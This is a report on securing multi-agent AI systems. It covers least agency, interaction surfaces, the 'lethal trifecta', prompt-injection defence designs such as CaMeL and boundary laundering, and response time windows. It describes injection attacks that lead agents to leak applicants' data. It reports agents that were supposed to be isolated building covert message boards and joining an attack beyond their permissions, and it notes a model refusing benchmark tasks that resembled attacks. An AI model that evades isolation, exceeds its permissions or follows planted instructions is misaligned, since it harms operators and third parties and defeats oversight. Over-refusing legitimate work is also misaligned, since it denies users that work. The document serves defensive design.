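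OWASP based the list on real incidents. In one involving the coding assistant Amazon Q, legitimate tools produced destructive results. In others, leaked passwords let agents act far outside their intended role. TechRepublic adds that many agents run on credentials they inherit from a person or another system, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. These cases are good evidence that agents often have more authority than they need, but they don't show how many of the incidents would have been prevented by least agency.

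### The argument for bounded agents

Hyland and colleagues go beyond permissions and want whole AI systems to consist of limited specialists. They argue from theory, analogy and other people's research, and report no experiment of their own. Their argument depends on several premises that a critic could reject.

Hyland and colleagues start from the premise that narrow agents are easier to understand than large general ones. As a general model grows, it becomes harder to interpret and has more ways to fail, whereas a tester can check the short list of things a narrow agent may receive, produce and use. A group of simple agents can still behave in ways that no single agent would, as the cascades in multi-agent experiments show. They accept this, but reply that people can record and read the messages between agents, while a large model's internal activity is hard to translate into human concepts.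 This advantage depends on the messages staying readable, and they admit that agents short of bandwidth might develop codes that people can't follow. Even readable messages aren't always enough, since the reviewing agents in *From Spark to Fire* didn't reliably stop false claims.

Another premise is that designers can remove dangerous abilities while keeping useful ones. This will often fail, because planning, persuasion and technical knowledge are useful for fraud or sabotage as well as honest work. Hyland and colleagues concede that bounding agents doesn't solve the problem, but argue that it can still separate the things that harm requires, such as knowledge and authority, or a proposal and its approval. For example, one agent might look for security holes in the shop's servers, another might install repairs, and a person might approve each repair.

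This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from limiting what agents are able to do to limiting what they may do. Security engineers have decades of experience with limiting authority but very little with removing selected abilities from a language model. Separation also doesn't help when the information itself is the harm, as when an agent explains how to make a poison, because the agent has then done the damage without further permission.

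Hyland and colleagues also assume that specialists can share out most work among themselves, as cells in a body or employees in a firm do. Some tasks are hard to divide this way, including open-ended research and strategy, and a specialist may fail badly when conditions change. Hyland and colleagues propose sending such tasks to general agents or people, and training specialists to recognise where their competence ends. They also accept that a single agent may do better when each step depends on the last. Their position is reasonable, but the tasks that need generality may well be the most valuable, in which case firms would still build and use powerful general agents where the stakes are highest. Hyland and colleagues say that the field lacks a theory of when a group outperforms a single agent on the same budget, and call this the most important open problem for groups of bounded agents.

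The last premise is that no part of the group regains all the power. Power is most likely to collect in a coordinator, because it needs to know a lot and direct everyone. Hyland and colleagues propose giving coordinators narrow mandates, using several that check one another, and passing critical decisions to people. The shop's coordinator might be able to choose which refund agent handles a complaint but not how much that agent pays. However, a coordinator with less information will make worse choices, and the delegation rule makes narrow mandates harder to apply, because a parent must hold every permission that its children need. Experiments are needed to find out how much a coordinator can give up and still be useful, and the answer probably varies by task.

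### Pressure to loosen the limits

Even if bounded agents are safer, competition may favour unbounded ones. This worry goes back to a dispute over a stricter limit, under which AI would be only a tool that informs people and leaves all actions to them. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Holden Karnofsky introduced the distinction between tools and agents in 2012 and thought that even human-level general AI would most naturally be a tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a safe tool would be hard to build and that developers wouldn't necessarily choose to build one.

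Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), gave an economic reason to expect companies to build agents. A tool must wait for a person to approve and carry out each action, which makes it slower and less valuable. Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools because they learn from the results of their own actions. A company that restricts itself to tools would lose to competitors that don't.

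So far the market has moved in the direction Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction from AI, attributes this to business sense and user demand. Hyland and colleagues agree that commercial incentives have favoured large general systems, but predict that rising computing costs will create some demand for small, specialised systems.

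Gwern's argument is much stronger against tools than against bounded agents. A bounded agent still acts alone and learns from the results, and the limit is no disadvantage until it blocks something useful. Firms have long limited what employees can spend without approval, and competition hasn't made them stop. The argument does apply to limits that often block or delay useful actions. If a rival shop refunds every customer within seconds, a shop that reviews each refund by hand will lose some customers.

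Limits also weaken gradually inside a single firm. Tymshare's compiler was safe when its programmers wrote it but became unsafe when Tymshare gave it permission to write to SYSX. To see the danger, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The rules for opening files grew to contain 14 "ands" and "ors". Each new permission created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that people legitimately used.

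Agents tend to accumulate permissions, because a missing permission stops work and draws complaints, while an unneeded one causes no trouble on an ordinary day. The number of combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. An agent with 10 permissions has 45 pairs that might be dangerous together, and one with 20 has 190. Some dangerous combinations are well known, such as access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication in one agent, but a reviewer who approves requests one at a time can miss even these.

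A permission that expires with the task, like the scopes in Zhan and colleagues' system, ends unless somebody asks for it again. Withdrawing a permission while an agent is using it is harder. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that immediate withdrawal may severely disrupt the user's work, while delayed withdrawal leaves sensitive data exposed.

### Failing together within the rules

A permission check establishes only whether an agent may take an action, so an agent acting for a false reason can still pass it. Suppose each of the shop's five refund agents may pay 200 refunds a day of up to $100 each. If all five follow the false rule, they can pay out $100,000 in a day without exceeding any limit. The stock agents can then order replacements for the unreturned goods within their own budgets.

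Zhan and colleagues make this point about agents in general, and cite an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal security evaluations, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used their legitimate credentials for a shared store of software packages to turn it into a message board. Monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance wasn't apparent and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the store, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack went far beyond what the agents had permission to do, but they had organised it through access that OpenAI had given them.

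Adding more bounded agents as checkers helps less than it seems to if they share weaknesses. If three checkers each miss a false refund 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, all three miss it once in 10. Hyland and colleagues warn that shared training data, shared tools and agents imitating one another can all cause correlated mistakes.

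Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one of the shop's agents may read customers' addresses and write to the shared notes but can't send e-mail. Another may read the notes and send e-mail but can't open the customer records. Neither agent alone can leak an address. But if the first copies an address into the notes and the second quotes the note in a message to a supplier, the address leaves the shop even though every step passes its permission check.

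## Interaction surface: what an agent can read, change and contact

The address in the shop's notes could reach a supplier even though neither agent had permission to leak it. To find such routes in advance, an operator needs to know everything an agent can read, change or contact. An agent's interaction surface is every channel through which it can affect, or be affected by, people, data, tools and other agents.

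Each entry in this list gives a channel, its direction, the party at the other end and the effect the channel could have. E-mail, for example, runs in both directions, connects the agent to anyone with an address, and could carry false claims in or private data out.

### Comparison with the attack surface

The term "interaction surface" has no settled meaning, but it is close to "attack surface", a term security engineers have long used. The computer scientists Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing defined a system's attack surface as the ways an attacker can enter it and cause damage. They proposed measuring it by counting the entry and exit points, communication channels and stored data that an attacker can use. Each item counts for more if it allows greater damage or takes less effort to reach.

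The interaction surface also includes channels that no attacker can use. If only the shop's own agents can write to the shared notes, the notes may add nothing to the attack surface, but a false refund rule can still spread through them. The AWS outage began when two of the company's own programs wrote to the same directory entry, with no attacker involved.

As with the attack surface, the number of channels is a poor measure of the danger. One channel that can pay out money may matter more than ten that only supply product descriptions. Honest mistakes involve no attacker whose effort could be measured, so how often the agent uses a channel is a more sensible measure. If a form brings in 400 complaints a day, each one could contain a false claim.

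The refund agent's surface might look like this before the shop tries to reduce it:

| Channel | Direction | Other party | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint form | In | Customers | A false claim or a hidden instruction |
| Order records | In | The shop's database | Exposure of other customers' data |
| Courier's web page | In | The courier, or anyone who can alter the page | A wrong delivery date |
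| Refund rules in the shared notes | Both | The other 39 agents | A false rule, taken in or passed on |
| Tool descriptions | In | Software suppliers | Choice of the wrong tool |
| Payment system | Out | Customers' banks | A wrong refund |
| E-mail | Both | Anyone | A leak of private data |
| Login shared with the stock agents | Both | The stock agents | Access to one another's files |

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the literature by five boundaries, which separate the agent from its users, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents, and the wider environment. An operator listing what an agent can read, change and contact could use these boundaries as a checklist, because it is easy to leave something out. Tool descriptions are among the less obvious entries. An agent reads a short text about each tool before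 it chooses one, and Jing and colleagues warn that this text can influence the choice before any tool has run.

### Reducing one agent's surface

The simplest way to reduce the surface is to remove channels. The refund agent uses e-mail only to tell customers the result, so the shop can have ordinary software send a fixed message whenever the payment system records a refund. The courier can send delivery dates straight to the order records, so the agent doesn't need the web. It does need the refund rules, but the shop can keep those on a page only a manager can edit. The shop can also give the agent its own login and approve each tool description before the agent sees it.

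Other channels can stay but carry less data. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommend applying the user's permissions when an agent retrieves data, before the data reaches the model. In the shop, a search during a complaint about order 5120 would return only that order, so the agent would not receive other records that it could leak.

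After these changes, the complaint form is the only channel that brings in free text from strangers. The shop can narrow it with typed inputs, which accept only certain kinds of value. Suppose the form asks for one of four reasons (late, damaged, missing or other) and a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100. A customer can then send only 4 × 101 = 404 different messages about a given order, none of which can contain a new refund rule.

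Typed outputs work the same way. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A separate model reads the untrusted parts of a page and may answer only with true or false, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list.

Typed channels can't carry details that fit none of the preset options. A customer whose parcel went to the wrong house has to choose "other" and wait for a person, even though an agent could have understood a one-sentence explanation. A value of the right type can also be false, as when a customer selects "damaged" for a lamp that isn't broken.

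The payment system needs a check on what the agent sends out. When the agent proposes a tool call, such as an $80 refund on order 5120, the software that carries out the call can apply Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default and refuse unless a rule permits this agent to make this call with these values. Rittenhouse and Johnson call default refusal the most critical design pattern for agent security. Help Net Security adds that the check still works when the model misbehaves or someone has tampered with its instructions.

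An operator can apply the same default to reading. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* proposes a system that hides all content from an agent except what its rules mark as trusted. If someone forgets a rule, the agent may see too little to complete its task, but the omission doesn't expose it to harmful content.

Writing these limits into the agent's instructions does not enforce them, because a persistent customer may talk the agent out of a rule such as "Never reveal another customer's order." Such instructions are still useful, since they take seconds to write, need no new software, and reduce the number of calls that the software has to refuse when the agent follows them. Limits enforced by software also need care, as capable agents have crossed boundaries that people had misconfigured or made too weak.

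### Private data, untrusted content and outside contact

Some channels are dangerous mainly in combination. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If one agent has all three, a stranger can write text telling it to send out the private data, and the agent can comply. Rittenhouse and Johnson likewise advise against giving all three to one agent.

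The original refund agent had all three parts of the trifecta because it read complaints, could open order records and could send e-mail. Removing its ability to send e-mail leaves only two of the three.

Meta's Rule of Two has a broader third item. Without human supervision, an agent may have at most two of the following in one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or communicate outside. Paying a refund changes something, so the refund agent breaks Meta's rule even if it can't send e-mail. The shop could have a person approve refunds, or it could split the agent in two. One agent would read complaints and fill in the typed form, and the other would open the order and pay the refund without seeing the customer's own words.

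Neither rule prevents every loss. A stock agent that reads suppliers' web pages and places orders may have no private data, so it satisfies both rules, but a false price on one of those pages could still lead it to buy 5,000 kettles. The rules also have to cover groups of connected agents, since each of the two agents that leaked an address would probably have satisfied them on its own.

### Six designs against prompt injection

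In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that a language model will process. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that resist such attacks. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The designs can also help when a text contains an honest mistake, because they restrict text according to its source, whatever the writer intended.

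The action selector is the strictest design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss it for a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. The chatbot matches each request to one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results, so nothing in the shop's data can mislead it. However, it turns away reasonable requests that the developers didn't foresee.

A plan-then-execute agent can use several tools in a row, but it must fix the list of calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then sending one e-mail to the boss's address. A hidden instruction in the calendar could change what the e-mail says, but not who receives it.

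In the map-reduce design, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. If the shop sorts 400 complaints this way, a hidden instruction in one complaint can spoil the answer for that complaint but not for the other 399.

The dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses one model to plan and use tools and a second model, which has no tools, to read untrusted text. The planning model never receives that text. Ordinary software stores the second model's answers under labels, so the planning model can direct the software to send "answer A" to the customer without receiving the answer's contents.

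Code-then-execute takes this division further, because the planner writes a complete computer program that calls the tools and the reading model.

Context minimization deals with customers who try to manipulate the agent directly. Suppose someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to trick it into giving a large discount. The agent turns the message into a database search, and software then deletes the message. The agent sees only the search results when it writes its reply, so the trick no longer has any effect.

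All of these designs make agents less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents that rely on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. An alternative is to let the agent do anything but have a person confirm each important action. This keeps the agent flexible, but loses much of the benefit of automation, and tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

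### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, implements the code-then-execute design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains clearly how it works. Suppose an employee of the shop types: "Read the complaint about order 5120. If the parcel was late, refund the $8 delivery fee and e-mail the customer."

1. A planning model reads this request, which the shop trusts, and writes a short program. It never sees the complaint.
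2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the complaint, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model answers whether the parcel was late.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Values calculated from other values inherit their labels.
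5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. For example, a policy could require the e-mail address to come from the shop's records and not from the complaint.

If the complaint includes an instruction to refund every late order in full, the instruction has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the complaint can't add one. But if the customer falsely claims that the parcel was late, the second model may answer yes, and the program will then pay $8, the most it can pay. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this kind of attack branch steering, because false information sends the program down a path that its author intended for another situation.

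CaMeL would stop the false rule in the shop's notes only if the shop treated the notes as data. If the shop treats them as trusted instructions, the planning model will read the rule and write full refunds into its programs. The operator still has to decide which sources to trust, and a wrong decision removes much of the protection.

CaMeL checks a tool call only when the program reaches it, so earlier steps may already have made changes that someone has to undo. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. Their software works out the paths the program could take and tests them against rules, such as a ban on cutting a computer off from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and tries to write a better program. To keep the number of paths finite, the software simplifies loops, so it will also reject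 some safe programs.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL protects a single agent, but a group of agents that each use it may still be vulnerable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three agents: one coordinated, one searched a database and one sent messages.

The researchers asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, a messaging service. They had planted an instruction in the database to send the information to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their programs, but the coordinator put the summary, with the planted instruction in it, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model followed the planted instruction and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details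 to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They prove that it can happen in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that a user can ask an agent to use the result of one call in the next, which most useful agents allow.

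Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into an instruction and separate data. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. If a tool returned the text to be sent, the coordinator may write "send the attached text to the attached recipient", but it can't paste the text into the instruction.

### What fixed plans cost in completed tasks

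The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in this benchmark and that agents completed a comparable share of the tasks.

The drawbacks were much greater when Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the same tools among several specialist agents under a coordinator. They tested five models with and without CaMeL. The columns for completed tasks come from runs without attacks, and the last column comes from 949 attacked runs per model.

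| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

The completion rates for Claude Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks. The model refused the other 52, possibly because the benchmark resembled an attack.

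Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks that succeeded when agents used CaMeL separately had all passed from one agent to another in the way described above.

GPT-4.1 gained the most security, but the number of tasks it completed fell from 76 to 24. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without multi-CaMeL, so adding it brought no measurable benefit, and the model completed 20 fewer tasks. However, these attacks came from a fixed set. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which people adapted their attacks to the models, and some attacks succeeded against every leading model. A fixed plan should hold up better against new attacks because it doesn't rely on the model to recognise them. It does rely on the interpreter, which can currently miss some indirect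 ways that untrusted data affects a value.

Stronger models usually lost fewer tasks, but not always. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for industrial equipment maintenance, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate from 87.5% to 79.5% and Claude Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that looks up an order and finds two parcels can decide to check both, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for a second parcel. When a specialist couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates, the coordinator's program, written before the answer arrived, sometimes used them anyway.

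This problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for every window and pop-up that might appear. Foerster and colleagues found that such plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. With these plans, agents built on leading models kept at most 57% of their normal performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

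Simplified versions of these defences can perform even worse. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that use a computer's command line. A check modelled on CaMeL left the attack success rate about the same. Progent, which applies permission rules to tool calls, lowered the agents' useful output by 64% to 75% on three of four models. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, so they aren't evidence against the full CaMeL system. But a firm that builds its own simplified version may well get similar results.

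These numbers support the common objection that narrow surfaces make agents less useful. If the shop's agents handled 400 complaints a day at GPT-5.5's two completion rates, the share left for people would rise from 13.4% to 34%, or about 82 more complaints a day. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 14 hours of extra work. Refunds are probably easier to plan than the benchmark's tasks, because most complaints follow the same few steps, so the actual increase should be smaller. A shop could also use fixed plans only for agents that handle money or private data. The objection is strongest for work such as research or troubleshooting, where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

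### Links between agents

The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of agents. If all 40 of the shop's agents can contact one another, there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If the shop divides them into eight groups of five, there are 10 pairs in each group and 80 in all. The groups still need some contact, so suppose one agent in each group serves as a gateway and the eight gateways can all contact one another. That adds 28 pairs, for a total of 108.

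Fewer pairs won't contain a fault if the gateways pass it on as readily as other agents do. If every gateway has a 30% chance of repeating a false claim from another gateway, the spread number among the eight is 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, so the claim will probably reach most groups. If the gateways check claims and repeat only 5% of the false ones, the number falls to 0.35. Such checks are much easier to install and maintain at eight gateways than at 40 agents. Typed messages would also help, because a gateway that passes on only order numbers and quantities can't pass on a refund rule.

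In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how the arrangement of agents affects their work. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. The overhead below is the extra work that coordination adds compared with using one agent.

| Arrangement | Error factor | Overhead |
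|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 0% |
| Coordinator who directs the others | 4.4 | 285% |
| Coordinator plus some direct links | 5.1 | 515% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 7.8 | 263% |
| Separate agents whose answers a program joins together | 17.2 | 58% |

The separate agents had no links, so they couldn't pass mistakes to one another, yet they had the worst error factor. Nothing corrected their mistakes, and the program that combined their answers didn't compare them. A coordinator adds links but also a place to catch errors. Cutting links therefore isn't enough if it also removes the checks.

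Kim and colleagues used the error factor to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, and estimated it from the amount of text the agents processed. It does not count wrong answers. Separate agents succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so the separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. After the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency, the error factor had no statistically significant relationship with performance.

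The best arrangement also depended on the task. On a financial analysis benchmark, where agents could study different documents at the same time, adding a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, adding a coordinator lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. The teams had at most four agents, so the results may not apply to 40. Still, they give the shop a reason to keep a checker in each group and to leave step-by-step jobs to single agents.

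### Shared files, memories and credentials

Any of the shop's 40 agents can influence any other by writing to the shared notes, even though a diagram might show only a line from each agent to the notes and none between agents. The agents form 780 pairs, and each pair can pass information both ways, so there are 1,560 possible routes. If only the five refund agents could write to the notes, there would be 195 routes (5 × 39).

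Diagrams usually leave out channels that nobody built for communication, such as a folder that a team shares to save work or a login it shares to save time. To find these channels, an operator can list everything each agent can change and, next to each item, every agent that reads it or depends on it. Any item that one agent can change and another depends on is a channel, whatever its official purpose.

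Shared memory carries information over time as well as between agents. A false note stored there can therefore mislead even an agent that the shop doesn't start until next month, whereas a message affects the agents that receive it. Jing and colleagues describe shared memory as a high-risk surface for this reason and note that undoing the damage is much harder than in a single-agent system.

Agents that share credentials can affect each other even when no text passes between them. If a shop's refund and stock agents use the same account, each may be able to open the other's files. Suppose the payment provider also limits that account to 100 requests a minute. A stock agent stuck in a loop could use up the limit and stop refunds. If the shop then blocks the account to stop the loop, it blocks the refund agents too. With separate accounts, the shop could block only the faulty agent.

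Multi-CaMeL's protection doesn't yet cover most of these channels. It assumes that agents form a tree and exchange information only through requests and answers. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared state for future work, but suggest as a general principle that information should not become more trusted just because it has moved from one agent to another.

The shop could apply this principle by having ordinary software label every note with its source, such as "a customer claimed this", "an agent concluded this" or "a manager decided this". Refund agents would accept rules only from managers, so they would reject the false rule, which would be labelled as an agent's conclusion. The software has to attach the labels because an agent that summarises several notes may leave them out. But if a conclusion drawn from a customer's claim keeps the customer's label, as it would in CaMeL, more and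 more notes will count as untrusted. Someone then has to check and approve the useful ones, or the agents will have to work without them.

A firm can do this only for channels it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the shop's stock agents order from a supplier that also uses agents, the shop can list the supplier as a counterparty and accept only order confirmations in a fixed format. But it can't see what the supplier's agents read, or which other companies share their memory.

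## Reaction window: the time left to stop a failure

The shop can't close every channel, so sooner or later a false rule will reach an agent that acts on it. The loss then depends on how fast the agent does harm and how long it takes to stop it. The reaction window is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the point after which nobody can prevent its harm. A response succeeds only if

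time to detect + time to decide + time to act < reaction window

Suppose one of the shop's stock agents schedules a mistaken $5,000 payment to a supplier at 2:00, and the bank will send it at 2:30. The payment shows up in the schedule at once, so the window is 30 minutes. An alert reaches a manager after 5 minutes, she takes 15 to confirm the mistake, and the bank takes 5 to cancel the payment. The response takes 25 minutes, so the payment is stopped in time. If she needs 25 minutes to confirm the mistake, the response takes 35 minutes and the bank sends the money before it can be stopped. A faster alert could shorten the response by at most 5 minutes.

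Deciding and acting can take longer than detecting a failure. In the AWS outage, an automatic response was making the load-balancer trouble worse, and engineers took twice as long to switch it off as monitoring had taken to detect the trouble.

### Similar intervals in chemical plants and cars

Engineers in chemical plants use the term "process safety time", which Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) defines, following an international standard, as the time between a failure in a process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't act. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an industry body, adds that the safety system should be fast enough even under worst-case conditions. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a related standard, IEC 61508, which ends the interval at the deadline for completing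 the action. This matches the end of a reaction window more closely, because a vessel that needs time to cool can become impossible to save before it bursts.

These definitions measure time from the failure, but a safety system can't respond until a sensor detects the problem. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the IEC 61511 committee, gives the example of a chemical reactor whose cooling pump fails. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, the temperature then climbs through its normal range, and the heat takes time to reach the sensor. The process safety time includes all of these delays, although the safety system can't use any of that time to respond.

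To put invented numbers on his example, suppose the vessel would burst five minutes after the pump fails, and the sensor triggers after four. A valve that takes 90 seconds to close would finish closing 30 seconds after the explosion, even though 90 seconds is well under the five-minute limit.

Marszal said in January 2025 that the committee planned to base its requirement on "maximum equipment response time", which starts when the sensor reaches the trigger level. The trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) separates the two intervals in the same way. A reaction window can start before the trigger, because a sign may be detectable before anyone has set an alarm for it.

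He also recommends dividing the available time among the parts of the safety system. Kenexis typically allows ten seconds in total: one for the sensor, one for the computer and eight for the valve, since valves move only about an inch a second. A valve supplier needs to know the eight-second limit, because it can't work out from the total how fast the valve must move. For the same reason, the shop should give its bank the 5-minute limit for a cancellation, and not only the 30-minute limit for the whole response.

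The equivalent in car safety is the fault-tolerant time interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), ISO 26262 defines it as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that detecting the fault and reaching a safe state must together take less time than this interval. The interval includes no separate allowance for deciding, presumably because engineers have chosen the car's response beforehand. Spreading a function over many components adds delay. Moving it to one central computer removes some of that delay but creates a single point of failure.

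*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) also applies these intervals to general IT systems, and *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies them to cyberattacks on cars. The 2023 paper counts time from the start of an attack and measures detection and reaction separately. One part of the automatic reaction, starting new software containers, took at most 1.71 seconds, about as long as a person would need to read the alert.

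The window can start at the fault or at the alarm, as long as engineers time the response from the same moment. The end of the window is harder to determine. Car makers can record exactly when a fault occurred, but *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that they rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event began. The shop would have the same difficulty with a leaked address, which does no harm until someone misuses it.

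### Five agents losing $1,500 a minute

A repeated fault creates a new deadline with every action, unlike the supplier payment, which has only one. Suppose the false refund rule makes the shop's five refund agents work through its list of past late orders, and each agent pays six $50 refunds a minute. The shop loses 5 × 6 × $50 = $1,500 a minute. If staff need 20 minutes to detect the fault, decide what to do and stop the agents, the loss is $30,000. The money leaves immediately, so staff have almost no time to stop any particular refund, and responding faster only prevents later ones.

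If the payment system accepts only one refund a minute from each agent, the loss falls to $250 a minute, or $5,000 in 20 minutes.

Alternatively, the payment system could hold every refund for 30 minutes before sending it. If staff stop the agents after 20 minutes and cancel every bad refund before it is sent, the company loses no money. At that point 600 refunds are waiting, and the first will be sent in ten minutes. A person who takes two minutes to check each refund could check only five in that time. Staff therefore need a command that freezes the whole queue, although it will also delay legitimate refunds.

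If the response takes T minutes, the hold lasts H minutes, and the agents approve r dollars a minute, the loss is r × (T − H) when T is greater than H, and zero otherwise. The table compares the 20-minute response with a 45-minute response.

| Measure | Loss in 20 minutes | Loss in 45 minutes | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $67,500 | None |
| One refund a minute per agent | $5,000 | $11,250 | A queue when more than five refunds a minute fall due |
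| 30-minute hold | $0 | $22,500 | Every refund arrives 30 minutes later |
| Both | $0 | $3,750 | Both delays |

The hold is better than the cap if staff respond quickly, but the cap is better once the response takes more than 36 minutes. The cap therefore matters more for a shop with nobody on duty at night.

The two measures also delay different customers. If 400 refunds are spread over an eight-hour day, fewer than one falls due each minute, so the cap of five a minute delays almost nobody. But if a courier's depot floods and 600 refunds fall due in an hour, the shop can pay only 300 of them in that hour, and the last customer waits an extra hour. The hold delays all 400 customers every day, by a combined 200 hours. Most of them probably wouldn't notice, since card refunds often take days to arrive anyway, but a shop that advertises instant refunds could no longer provide them.

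### Ways to lengthen the window

Most rate limits allow short bursts so that a rush of legitimate requests doesn't immediately cause a queue. A common design gives each agent a store of permits that gains one a minute and holds at most ten, and each refund uses one permit. An agent that has been idle can pay ten refunds at once and then one a minute, so in 20 minutes a faulty agent could pay 30 refunds instead of 20. The five agents would then lose $7,500 instead of $5,000. If another agent can start new refund agents, the shop also needs a limit on the account they all pay from.

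**Holding periods.** A hold suits actions that can wait and be cancelled, such as payments and outgoing email. It also works for deletions if the software hides a file at once and erases it a week later. But other agents may treat a pending action as final. If a stock agent sees an order marked "refunded" during a 30-minute hold and buys a replacement, cancelling the refund won't cancel the purchase. The system should mark the order "refund pending" until the money leaves.

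In a **staged rollout**, a new rule or program goes to one agent first and to the others later. One refund agent with a bad rule loses $300 a minute, or $6,000 in the 20 minutes staff take to stop it. If the shop adds another agent every ten minutes, a second agent will have had the rule for ten minutes by then, and the loss rises to $9,000. Each stage therefore has to last longer than staff take to respond. Cloudflare moved to staged configuration changes after its 2025 outages.

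**Permissions that expire.** If each agent's permission to pay refunds expires after 15 minutes unless renewed, the five agents can lose at most $22,500 before it expires, even if nobody notices the fault. Renewal has to depend on a check that a faulty agent would fail, such as whether each refund matches a recent complaint. Renewing every permission automatically provides no protection. Expiry also means that if the renewal system fails, everything that depends on it fails too, as happened when AWS's server leases expired during its outage.

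### Ways to shorten the response

The shop can detect a failure sooner by sending an alert when refunds exceed complaints, and can decide sooner by naming in advance who may stop the agents and at what point. Giving each agent its own login also helps, because staff can see at once which agent made a payment. If someone has tested it, a single switch that stops all refunds lets staff act faster.

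In security guidance reported by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring "attack surface minutes", or how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. They want software to suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. Their containment plan simultaneously withdraws the agent's credentials, blocks outgoing traffic, disables its tools and restricts its data.

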